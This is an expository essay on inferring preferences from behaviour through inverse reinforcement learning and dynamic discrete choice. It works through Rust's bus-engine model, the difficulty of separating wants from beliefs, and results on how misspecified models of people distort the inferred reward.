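# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when beliefs may be wrong

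## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what a person wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much the person values taking that action there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Economists have worked on the inverse task since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and they call the reward utility.

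People act on their beliefs as well as their wants. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may hate getting wet or may have misread the forecast, and his behaviour alone doesn't show which. Inferring a reward function from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about what the person believed, usually that their beliefs were correct.

### Two traditions

The standard example in economics is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs that would explain these decisions, including the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down, which accounting records don't show. Operations researchers had long derived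 the best replacement strategy from a known objective. Rust inferred the objective from the strategy, which he called the "inverse" problem.

Machine learning researchers took up the same task about a decade later. Russell (1998) raised it at a conference on learning theory in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to learn skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had already seen that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Brian Ziebart and colleagues then gave the problem a probabilistic formulation in papers of 2008 and 2010. In the 2008 paper they applied their method to taxi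 drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

The two fields use the reward for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to an untried government policy. Denmark, for instance, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history is little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes how economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel made most citizens better off, increased revenue and reduced carbon emissions. Machine learning researchers want a reward to give an artificial agent. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google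 Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

How much it matters whether the inferred reward is the true one depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer who only wants to imitate a demonstrator can use a false reward as long as it helps with imitation, but someone who wants to know the demonstrator's actual preferences needs the true one.

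### States, actions and the Bellman equation

Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. In Zurcher's case they are:

- the states s: the mileage on an engine since its last replacement;
- the actions a: keep or replace;
- the reward r(s, a): here a negative number, since running an old engine costs money and a replacement cost about $8,000 on average;
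- the dynamics p(s′ | s, a): the probability that the next state is s′ when the person takes action a in state s;
- the discount factor β, between 0 and 1: the weight on next month's reward relative to this month's.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. A policy, written π(a | s), is the probability with which the person takes each action in each state. (In economics the word usually means a tax or a regulation.)

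A good decision has to weigh the future as well as the present. Let V(s) stand for the total discounted reward that a person can expect from state s onwards when choosing as well as possible. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of itself:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being somewhere is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the places it might lead. The quantity inside the braces is the value of one particular action, and the usual symbol for it is Q(s, a). The circularity is harmless. Start from any guess at V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat; because β is below 1, each round shrinks the error, and the guesses close in on a single solution. So once r, p and β are fixed, the best action in each state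 follows.

### Why the same person acts differently in the same state

In the simplest version of Zurcher's problem, the best policy is to replace an engine once its mileage passes some threshold. But his records show replacements at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Discussing the paper in *Lecture notes*, Shum points out that a threshold rule cannot explain why Zurcher might replace one engine at 20,000 miles and not another. Such records have probability zero under every candidate reward, so a statistician cannot use them to compare rewards.

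To fix this, Rust gave each action an extra payoff, ε(a), that Zurcher could see and Rust could not. For example, an engine might sound rough, or a mechanic might be free that week. Zurcher then picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). He still optimises perfectly, but his choices look random to an observer who cannot see ε(a).

To get a usable formula, economists assume that these hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) set out its properties in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. The chance that a standard Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and deriving the formula from there takes three steps.

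1. The chance that a rival action b scores below x in total is exp(−e^(Q(b)) · e^(−x)). For several rivals, multiply these together, which adds up the e^(Q(b)) terms in the exponent.
2. The density of action a's own total at x is e^(Q(a)) · e^(−x) · exp(−e^(Q(a)) · e^(−x)). Multiply this by the result of step 1 to get the density for "a scores x and everything else scores less".
3. Integrate over x. With u = e^(−x), and S for the sum of e^(Q(b)) over all the actions including a, the integral becomes that of e^(Q(a)) · e^(−Su) from zero to infinity, which is e^(Q(a)) / S.

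The probability of choosing a is therefore

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

with the sum over all available actions b. This is softmax choice (economists say multinomial logit). The log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their values. If replacing beats keeping by one unit, Zurcher replaces 73% of the time; if it wins by three units, 95%. A scale parameter can make the person more or less erratic, but a person with strong preferences and a lot of noise behaves just like one with weak preferences and little noise. Analysts therefore fix the scale at 1, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, do, and read rewards in those units.

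The hidden payoffs also change the Bellman equation, since Zurcher knows there will be more of them next month. The value of arriving in s′ is now the expected value of the best option there, hidden payoff included. For Gumbel draws centred on zero, that expectation is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) log Σ exp Q(s′, b)

Machine learning researchers derive the same pair of equations without any hidden payoffs. They assume that the person's policy really is random and that the person receives a bonus for randomness, equal to the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Maximising expected value plus entropy, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives Q(a) − log π(a) − 1 = constant. So π(a) is proportional to exp Q(a), which is softmax again. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026)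 proves that with matching scales the two accounts yield the same values, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

Adding an entropy bonus to the reward amounts to assuming that people value randomness in their own policy. Rawat and Rust find this odd as psychology, because it isn't clear why anyone would care how random their policy is, though they mention a model of one-off choices in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information. Skalse and Abate are more sympathetic, and give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who knows they sometimes miss trains may sensibly prefer the direct train, because a mistake would matter less, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this preference.

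A third version, Boltzmann rationality, applies the softmax formula to the ordinary Q from the first Bellman equation. Here the randomness represents mistakes. This is slightly strange, because the person makes mistakes now but values each action as though every later choice will be perfect. How the randomness is interpreted matters to anyone who plans to act on the result, because overruling Zurcher's surprising decisions does harm if they reflect things only he could see, but helps if they are mistakes.

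### From choices to rewards

With choice probabilities in hand, inferring the reward is a familiar statistical problem. The analyst writes down a family of candidate rewards with unknown parameters θ; for Zurcher these might be the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs climb with mileage. For any θ, solving the Bellman equation gives a policy π_θ, and the probability of the whole record, its likelihood, is a product over months t:

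L(θ) = Π π_θ(a_t | s_t) · p(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this product largest. Rust's procedure had an outer loop that tried values of θ and an inner loop that solved the Bellman equation for each one. On an IBM PC in 1987, each trial took about four minutes.

In machine learning the reward is often a weighted sum of features such as travel time or distance. The slope of the log-likelihood is then the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the fitted policy would produce, so the two match at the best fit. Ziebart and colleagues started with this match as a requirement, looked for the most random policy that meets it, and derived softmax choice. Their 2008 version counted randomness in the world as well as randomness in the person's choices. Rawat and Rust say this biases the modelled person towards taking risks when outcomes are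 uncertain. The 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the choices.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used a Bayesian method that multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the likelihood of the observed behaviour, giving a posterior distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. In an example with only two candidates for Zurcher, he either dreads breakdowns, in which case replacing is better than keeping by one unit at a certain mileage, or is relaxed about them, in which case keeping is better by one unit. If the two candidates are equally likely at first, one replacement at that mileage raises the probability that he dreads breakdowns to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Ramachandran and Amir used Boltzmann rationality for the likelihood, but the same update works with either of the other versions.

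### Where beliefs enter

Those one-unit gaps depend on probabilities as well as the reward, because the analyst had to average over next month's possible states to compute them. The probabilities ought to be Zurcher's own, since he was the one deciding. Beliefs enter mainly here, as the p inside the expected future value. If he expected a bus to cover 5,000 miles next month when it was going to cover 3,000, he based his decision on the 5,000.

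The likelihood contains p a second time, as a separate factor that gives the probability of the mileage the buses actually covered. Rust used the same parameters in both places. His abstract describes them as "Zurcher's expectations of the future values of the state variables", but they also have to fit the odometer readings. This is the assumption of rational expectations, that the subjective beliefs on which a person acts equal the true probabilities. It is convenient because the analyst can estimate a person's beliefs by counting what happened, without asking about them.

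An inferred reward can also include the agent's beliefs. Rust's running costs include the probability of an unexpected engine failure multiplied by its cost. He had no data on breakdowns, so he could estimate only total running costs, not their components. If Zurcher had overestimated the risk of failure, the estimated costs would have been higher, and nothing in the estimate would have shown that the excess came from a mistake. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that when a reward depends on what happens next, an analyst can average over outcomes and write it as r(s, a), but this simplified reward is equivalent to the original only under one particular set of dynamics.

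A person's false beliefs about the state can also mislead the inference, because the formula for π(a | s) uses the state that the observer wrote down, while the person acts on the state they think they are in. A driver who doesn't know that a bridge has closed will head for it, and an observer who assumes the driver does know will conclude that the driver prefers a longer route. When people see only part of their world, the observer has to replace s with the probabilities that the person assigns to the possible states.

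Rust had decent grounds for trusting Zurcher's expectations. Zurcher had over 20 years' experience in bus maintenance, which Rust considered plenty of time to learn, and he presumably wanted to keep his job. This reasoning is persuasive for monthly mileage, which Zurcher could read off an odometer, but less so for rare events or for people facing a decision for the first time.

Some newer methods, called "model-free", also assume rational expectations, even though p appears nowhere in them. They work from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Where the Bellman equation requires an average over next states, the algorithm uses the recorded next state. Over many records the errors cancel and the result approaches the true average, which may differ from the average the person expected. The method therefore treats the person's expectations as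 correct. Rawat and Rust write that model-free IRL "is not assumption-free", and they consider the rational expectations assumption potentially dubious.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serial fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. The decision depends on what a reader expects from the next chapter, and it seems hard to specify a probability distribution over unread chapters. The model-free estimate instead uses the chapters that actually followed. If a reader stops because she wrongly expects a dull chapter, her decision counts as evidence that she did not much want the good one that followed.

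## Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from beliefs

A commuter crosses a river every morning, either through a tunnel or over a bridge. The tunnel always takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 20, or 40 if it is jammed, and she must choose before she can see the traffic. Each minute of travel lowers her reward by 0.2 units, and she chooses by a softmax rule with a noise scale of 1. Over many months she takes the tunnel on 73.1% of mornings. An observer wants to know whether she likes tunnels for their own sake.

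Let k be her taste for tunnels, and q the probability she gives to a jam. The tunnel is worth k − 0.2 × 30, or k − 6. She expects the bridge to take 20 + 20q minutes, so it is worth −4 − 4q. Under softmax choice, the log-odds of taking the tunnel equal the difference between these values, k − 2 + 4q. Taking the tunnel 73.1% of the time means log-odds of 1, so k = 3 − 4q.

| Believed chance of a jam | Expected time on the bridge | Taste for tunnels | Predicted share of tunnel trips |
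|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 min | 3 | 73.1% |
| 0.25 | 25 min | 2 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 30 min | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 35 min | 0 | 73.1% |
| 1 | 40 min | −1 | 73.1% |

Suppose the bridge really jams on a quarter of mornings. If the commuter knows this, her taste for tunnels is 2, and she would travel ten extra minutes to use one. If she believes it jams on three quarters of mornings, her taste is 0, and she takes the tunnel because she thinks it is quicker. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, and watching her for longer doesn't help because they make the same prediction for every morning. A Bayesian observer who starts at even odds between them stays there, whereas two engine replacements were enough to move the observer in the Zurcher example from even odds to 88%.

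An observer who assumes rational expectations picks the row with the true probability, 0.25. If the commuter actually believes the probability is 0.75, the observer overstates her taste by 2 units, because she overestimates the bridge's travel time by ten minutes and each minute counts for 0.2 units.

Because q lies between 0 and 1, the data limit her taste to between −1 and 3. But if we don't also know how much she values a minute, any taste fits the data.

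More hangs on the same ambiguity in hiring. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, describes an employer at a job fair who can see some characteristic of each applicant, such as ethnicity or gender. Applicants from two groups are equally likely to do the job well. The employer might underestimate one group's chances. Or the employer might know the chances and simply get less out of a success, and mind a failure more, when the worker comes from that group. Either way the employer hires fewer of them. Accurate figures on job performance could correct the false belief but would do nothing about the distaste, so anyone trying to change the employer's behaviour needs to know which it is. (Duraj shows that records of job outcomes and of choices from varied sets of options can separate the two, under conditions on utility.)

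### Counting the unknowns

The same difficulty arises in long sequences of decisions as in the commuter's one simple choice. Under softmax choice, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their values, so a person's policy shows only how much better one action is than another in the same state. Adding 100 to the value of every action in a state would not change the person's behaviour.

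To see how much this leaves open, compare what the observer can measure with what the observer wants to know. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. In each state the policy consists of |A| probabilities that sum to one, so |A| − 1 of them are free. That makes |S|(|A| − 1) measurable numbers in all. The unknowns are:

- the reward, with one number for each state and action: |S||A|;
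- the person's beliefs about the dynamics, with |S| probabilities that sum to one for each state and action: |S||A|(|S| − 1);
- the discount factor: 1.

The unknowns add up to 1 + |S|²|A|. If an analyst sorts Zurcher's mileages into 90 brackets, with two actions in each, there are 90 measurable numbers and 16,201 unknowns. There are far more unknowns than equations, though Rawat and Rust describe the result of a similar comparison as "more equations than unknowns". Even an analyst who takes the beliefs and the discount factor as given still has to find 180 rewards from 90 numbers, and needs further restrictions, such as a known reward for one action in every state.

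A count of this kind is suggestive but doesn't prove anything, because equations sometimes pin down more than their number would suggest. The proof is a reward function that fits any behaviour whatever, under any beliefs:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

We can check it by guessing that every state has value zero. The expected future value is then also zero, whatever the dynamics and the discount factor, so Q(s, a) = log π(a | s). The value of a state is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is now log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, as guessed. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so the guess is right. Putting Q into the softmax formula gives back π.

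At a mileage where Zurcher replaces the engine 73% of the time, this reward is −0.31 for replacing and −1.31 for keeping. Someone with this reward doesn't care about breakdowns or repair bills. He prefers replacing engines at that mileage, and would go on doing so even if engines began to last twice as long. His beliefs have no effect on what he does, so he could even believe that engines never wear out. According to Rawat and Rust, this reward equals the true reward, plus the discounted value the person expects from the next state, minus the value of the present state, so it includes Zurcher's expectations, right or wrong, as if they were wants.

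### When the planning is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the person gets from wants and beliefs to actions. Real people also forget things, give in to temptation and fail to think ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about this process. They call the process the planner, a function that maps a reward function to a policy and includes false beliefs along with every other bias. A planner and a reward explain a person's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward yields the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy and environment, so their result does not depend on a shortage of data.

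Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They also cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an artificial agent does to serve a person, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought that this part of the paper added little to Everitt's theorem, and advised giving more weight to the part about simplicity.

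Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. One might hope to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then point to some absurd explanations that are very short. Applied to a Zurcher who follows a fixed rule, these are:

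- He wants nothing, and handles engines by blind routine.
- He wants only to do whatever he in fact does at each mileage, and always succeeds.
- He wants to avoid doing whatever he in fact does, and always fails.

(The man who wants only to do what he does has a deterministic version of the log-policy reward.) Any program that fully explains Zurcher's behaviour can also print that behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that program plus a few extra lines, so it is close to the shortest possible explanation.

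Simplicity also does little to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. If the sign of the reward in the correct explanation is reversed, and the planner reverses it back before doing anything else, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only two minus signs longer. On the podcast AXRP (2020), host Daniel Filan asked whether someone who pursues a goal perfectly can be told apart from someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that they cannot without additional assumptions.

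For simplicity to favour a wrong explanation, the right one must also be clearly longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A correct explanation would have to record that this was a mistake, how large it was, and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd explanations need none of this, because in them the person is always right or always wrong.

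People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about which answer to a well-known choice puzzle was rational, some changed their minds. To explain behaviour fully, we have to take a side in such disputes, which adds information that isn't in the behaviour. People have also tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality, without success.

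### How far the argument reaches

The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture that a correct account of someone's wants and errors is longer than the absurd explanations. These arguments show that the correct account would be long, but it could still be the shortest there is. If people do pursue their wants by some imperfect procedure, the shortest program for their behaviour might consist of those wants and that procedure. The absurd explanations would have to contain that program too, so they would be slightly longer. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version didn't justify the assumption of extra complexity, but found the reply to the reviews convincing. Nobody has proved the conjecture. My guess is that it is true for a different reason, which is that brains evolved to produce behaviour, and the shortest description of a brain may not divide into wants and planning.

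How close the two explanations are in simplicity depends on the programming language. Under the usual form of this preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the reversed explanation is 1,024 times less likely than the original. But in a language whose basic search command finds the smallest number instead of the largest, the ordinary maximiser needs an extra minus sign. The choice of language should not decide whether we conclude that Zurcher likes or hates working engines. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that there is no settled definition of one.

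This argument does not discredit physics as well, because physicists can set up new conditions and see whether their laws still hold. This lets them reject a theory that fits every observation only by putting the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and adding laws that do nothing. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already knows what the person would do in every state, so new conditions would not resolve the ambiguity.

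A more practical reply is that people routinely work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. In practice, the theorem applies only to an observer who starts with nothing but a preference for short explanations, and no human observer is in that position. Someone who knows that the commuter listens to the traffic news has good reason to favour one row of the table. However, agreement between observers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because people who share an assumption will agree even where it is false.

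Machine learning researchers would like an algorithm to learn such assumptions from data. Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a blog version of the argument, asks whether a system could learn people's biases and rewards at the same time, and answers, "Not without more assumptions." Skalse and Abate describe the result in similarly limited terms, as one about learning both from a single stream of data with a bias towards joint simplicity. The result does not rule out learning about people's biases from another source.

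An observer can ask people what they want, but speaking is also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume that they know what they want and are being honest about it. Under that assumption, if a woman says she ought to be exercising instead of watching television, then watching television seems to be the lapse.

Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob could beat her only with four tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the stronger one. The two explanations involve opposite rewards and opposite beliefs about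 Bob's hand, but the same action. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when they were good or bad. Even then, the reader of the code would have to be confident that a variable named "probability of winning" stood for that. Finding such a variable in a human brain would itself require a research project.

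### Why bets do not settle the matter

An obvious way to find out what the commuter believes is to offer her a bet. If she will pay up to 75 pence for a ticket that pays a pound when the bridge jams, she presumably thinks a jam is 75% likely. Decision theorists have long defined beliefs through bets, and the best-known result is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy Savage's axioms, the person chooses as though maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed apart from its scale and zero point. This seems to separate wants from beliefs, which the commuter's route choices could not do.

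But we can infer her belief from the ticket price only if a pound is worth as much to her on a jammed morning as on a clear one. That is a safe assumption for small sums and traffic jams. Robert Aumann described a case where it isn't in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), which the economist Jacques Drèze printed with a chapter of his own. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops the case. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is worth having, and a decision theorist offers him bets to try to discover it.

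Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, and that he would enjoy money half as much if she died. A bet that pays 100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays 100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He bets exactly like a man who enjoys money equally in both cases and puts her chance of survival at two thirds. If her death would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, he would pay nothing for a bet on it, and would seem certain that she will live. In both versions his preferences satisfy every one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist has no sign that the inferred probability is wrong.

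Other reactions do break Savage's axioms. If he would become cautious after her death, a sum x might then be worth only √x to him. He is offered a bet on her death, which he thinks 50% likely, and a bet on an event that he thinks 10% likely and that requires her survival. If each bet pays 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think the 10% event more likely. If each pays 9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and he seems to think the opposite. The axioms forbid such reversals, so in this case his choices reveal that the method has failed.

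Baccelli attributes the general formula behind the undetectable cases to the economist Edi Karni, among others. If a person gives state s the probability b(s), and x has utility u(s, x) in that state, the person's choices depend on the sum of b(s) · u(s, x) over states. Multiplying each state's probability by any positive number c(s) and dividing its utilities by the same number leaves these products unchanged. Rescaling the new probabilities so that they sum to one changes every product by the same factor, which affects no choice. For Mr Smith, setting c to 1 if his wife lives and ½ if she dies turns probabilities of ½ and ½ into ⅔ and ⅓, and turns his two utilities into a single one.

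So Savage's probabilities are unique only among explanations in which utility does not depend on the state. His axioms guarantee that one such explanation exists, but not that it is the true one. Baccelli finds that without that restriction, bets can establish only that a person gives an event some probability above zero, not how likely the person thinks it is. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms for people whose utility does depend on events, but the probabilities in their representation are not unique either. They then offer an economic argument for choosing one set of probabilities.

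Rust assumed something about Zurcher's beliefs in order to learn what he wanted, whereas Savage's method assumes something about wants in order to learn beliefs. How serious a limitation this is depends on the subject. Economists who study insurance routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health, because it plausibly does. Baccelli notes that insurers may need to know both beliefs and utilities when they cover rare catastrophes, for which there are few statistics and they have to rely on expert opinion. Money may also be worth much more, or much less, after such a catastrophe than before it.

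## When people have a wrong picture of how the world works

The observer assumed that the commuter knew the true chance of a jam, and so wrongly inferred that she liked tunnels enough to travel ten minutes longer to use one. In fact, she had a false belief about the bridge. People make systematic errors about the dynamics, or how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a 1981 study in which people's judgements about thrown objects fitted an Aristotelian theory of impetus better than Newton's laws. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate their control over chance events.

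In the simplest case, a person holds a false belief and never learns from experience that it is wrong. Even then, researchers disagree about how much a small error in the beliefs attributed to that person can distort the inferred reward.

### How small an error can do damage

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what an observer can guarantee when the assumed account of the person is slightly wrong. They define a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Softmax choice, with a given discount factor and given dynamics, is one such function. The person has a true reward R* and decides by a model g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). The observer assumes a model f and, with unlimited data, arrives at some reward R_h that satisfies

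f(R_h) = g(R*)

The assumed model f is robust to within ε if, for any R*, every R_h that satisfies this equation is within a distance ε of R*. Skalse and Abate also require that f would meet the same error bound if it were correct, and that f can produce any policy that g can, so that the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.

Distance needs a careful definition here. Doubling every reward changes nobody's preferences, though the numbers move a long way. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost equal numerically and rank everything in opposite orders. What matters is how a reward function ranks policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these operations turns one into the other:

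- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, and so brings reward forward or puts it off at a rate that discounting cancels;
- redistribution, which raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, leaving the average under the dynamics unchanged.

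The 2023 paper treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it did not distinguish slight errors from huge ones. The 2024 paper uses a distance called STARC, which removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies and measures what remains. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one is almost useless.

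An observer who gets the discount factor wrong by any amount, however small, can guarantee little about how close the inferred reward is to the true one. Skalse and Abate prove this for optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. They explain it with a three-state example, to which we add numbers here. A driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Suppose we add 910 points to the reward for reaching the café and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the onward drive. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the changes cancel, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer cannot tell from the driver's behaviour whether they belong in the reward. But if the driver's discount factor is really 0.90, the changes make stopping worth 910 − 900 = 10 points more. That is enough to make a driver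 who slightly preferred going straight to work prefer to stop. Scaling up both changes makes the gap as large as one likes.

False beliefs about the dynamics cause the same kind of problem, this time through redistribution. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a player who tries to step right is equally likely to land one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One player earns 1 point for any move that ends further right and loses 1 for any that ends further left. Another loses 1 point for a step straight to the right but earns 2 for either rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both players gain 1 point on average by trying to go right, lose 1 by trying to go left, and gain nothing by trying to go up or down, so they behave identically. On a dry floor,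 the first should go right and the second should go left.

Suppose the floor is dry and both players wrongly think it is slippery. Both head right, and an observer who assumes they know it is dry concludes that both like stepping right. This is the exact opposite of the second player's real preference. The theorem holds even if the believed and assumed dynamics differ for only one action in one state, and by an arbitrarily small amount.

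An error in the noise scale only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. But Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, is robust to arbitrary small changes in the observed policy. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee acts almost the same as someone who slightly prefers coffee to tea, so a tiny error in the recorded behaviour can make one look like the other. It doesn't help to require every reward function to have a certain size in order to rule out weak preferences, because most of that size can consist of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

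More data or better algorithms will not overcome these limits, because the theorems already assume unlimited data. Knowing more about the reward might help. If the observer knows that each minute of travel lowers the commuter's reward by 0.2 units, an error of 0.01 in the chance of a jam shifts her inferred taste for tunnels by only 0.04. The same error could shift the inferred value of the bridge by 10 only if a clear crossing were worth 1,000 units more than a jammed one, which is implausibly large. But a single pair of reward functions can rule out robustness as defined, even a pair as implausible as this. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst case, and they sketch a version that requires success only with high probability. They also suggest restricting the set of rewards, but warn that the observer must then be sure that the set still contains the true reward.

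### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although its first result is also discouraging. The reward depends on parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely under an assumed model of the person. The paper measures the error in this model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's actual policy, which is zero if the two agree and grows as the person's choices become more surprising under the model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

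Hong and colleagues show that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on a parameter θ. High numbers earn more if θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more if it is near 0. The person picks 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But θ could be near 0 if the person decides as the observer assumes, except that they greatly overrate a tiny interval around the number they picked. Narrowing the interval can make the difference between the person and the assumed model as small as one likes, but the observer still infers a θ near 1. They prove that such a person exists for any assumed model and any set of recorded choices from a continuous range, and that the squared error in θ is then more than half the largest possible. They consider such people unlikely, because these people's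 errors would have to fall exactly on the choices the observer happened to record.

The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of the probability of a choice against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues show that

expected (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the person visits. With unlimited data, a short argument gives this result:

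1. The observer chooses θ̃ because the model fits the behaviour best there.
2. Since the fit bends at a rate of at least c, moving a distance d away from θ̃ worsens it by at least (c/2)d².
3. At θ*, the fit falls short of perfect by D, so it can't be more than D worse than at θ̃. Hence (c/2)d² is at most D.

We can check this bound on the commuter. Her taste for tunnels is 0, but she believes that the bridge jams 75% of the time, so she takes the tunnel on 73.1% of mornings. The observer's model, with a 25% chance of a jam and a taste of 0, predicts that she takes it on 26.9%. The divergence between her actual choices and this prediction is 0.46. If the observer knows that her taste lies between 0 and 2, then c is 0.197 and the bound on the squared error is 4.7. The observer infers a taste of 2, which gives a squared error of 4, within the bound.

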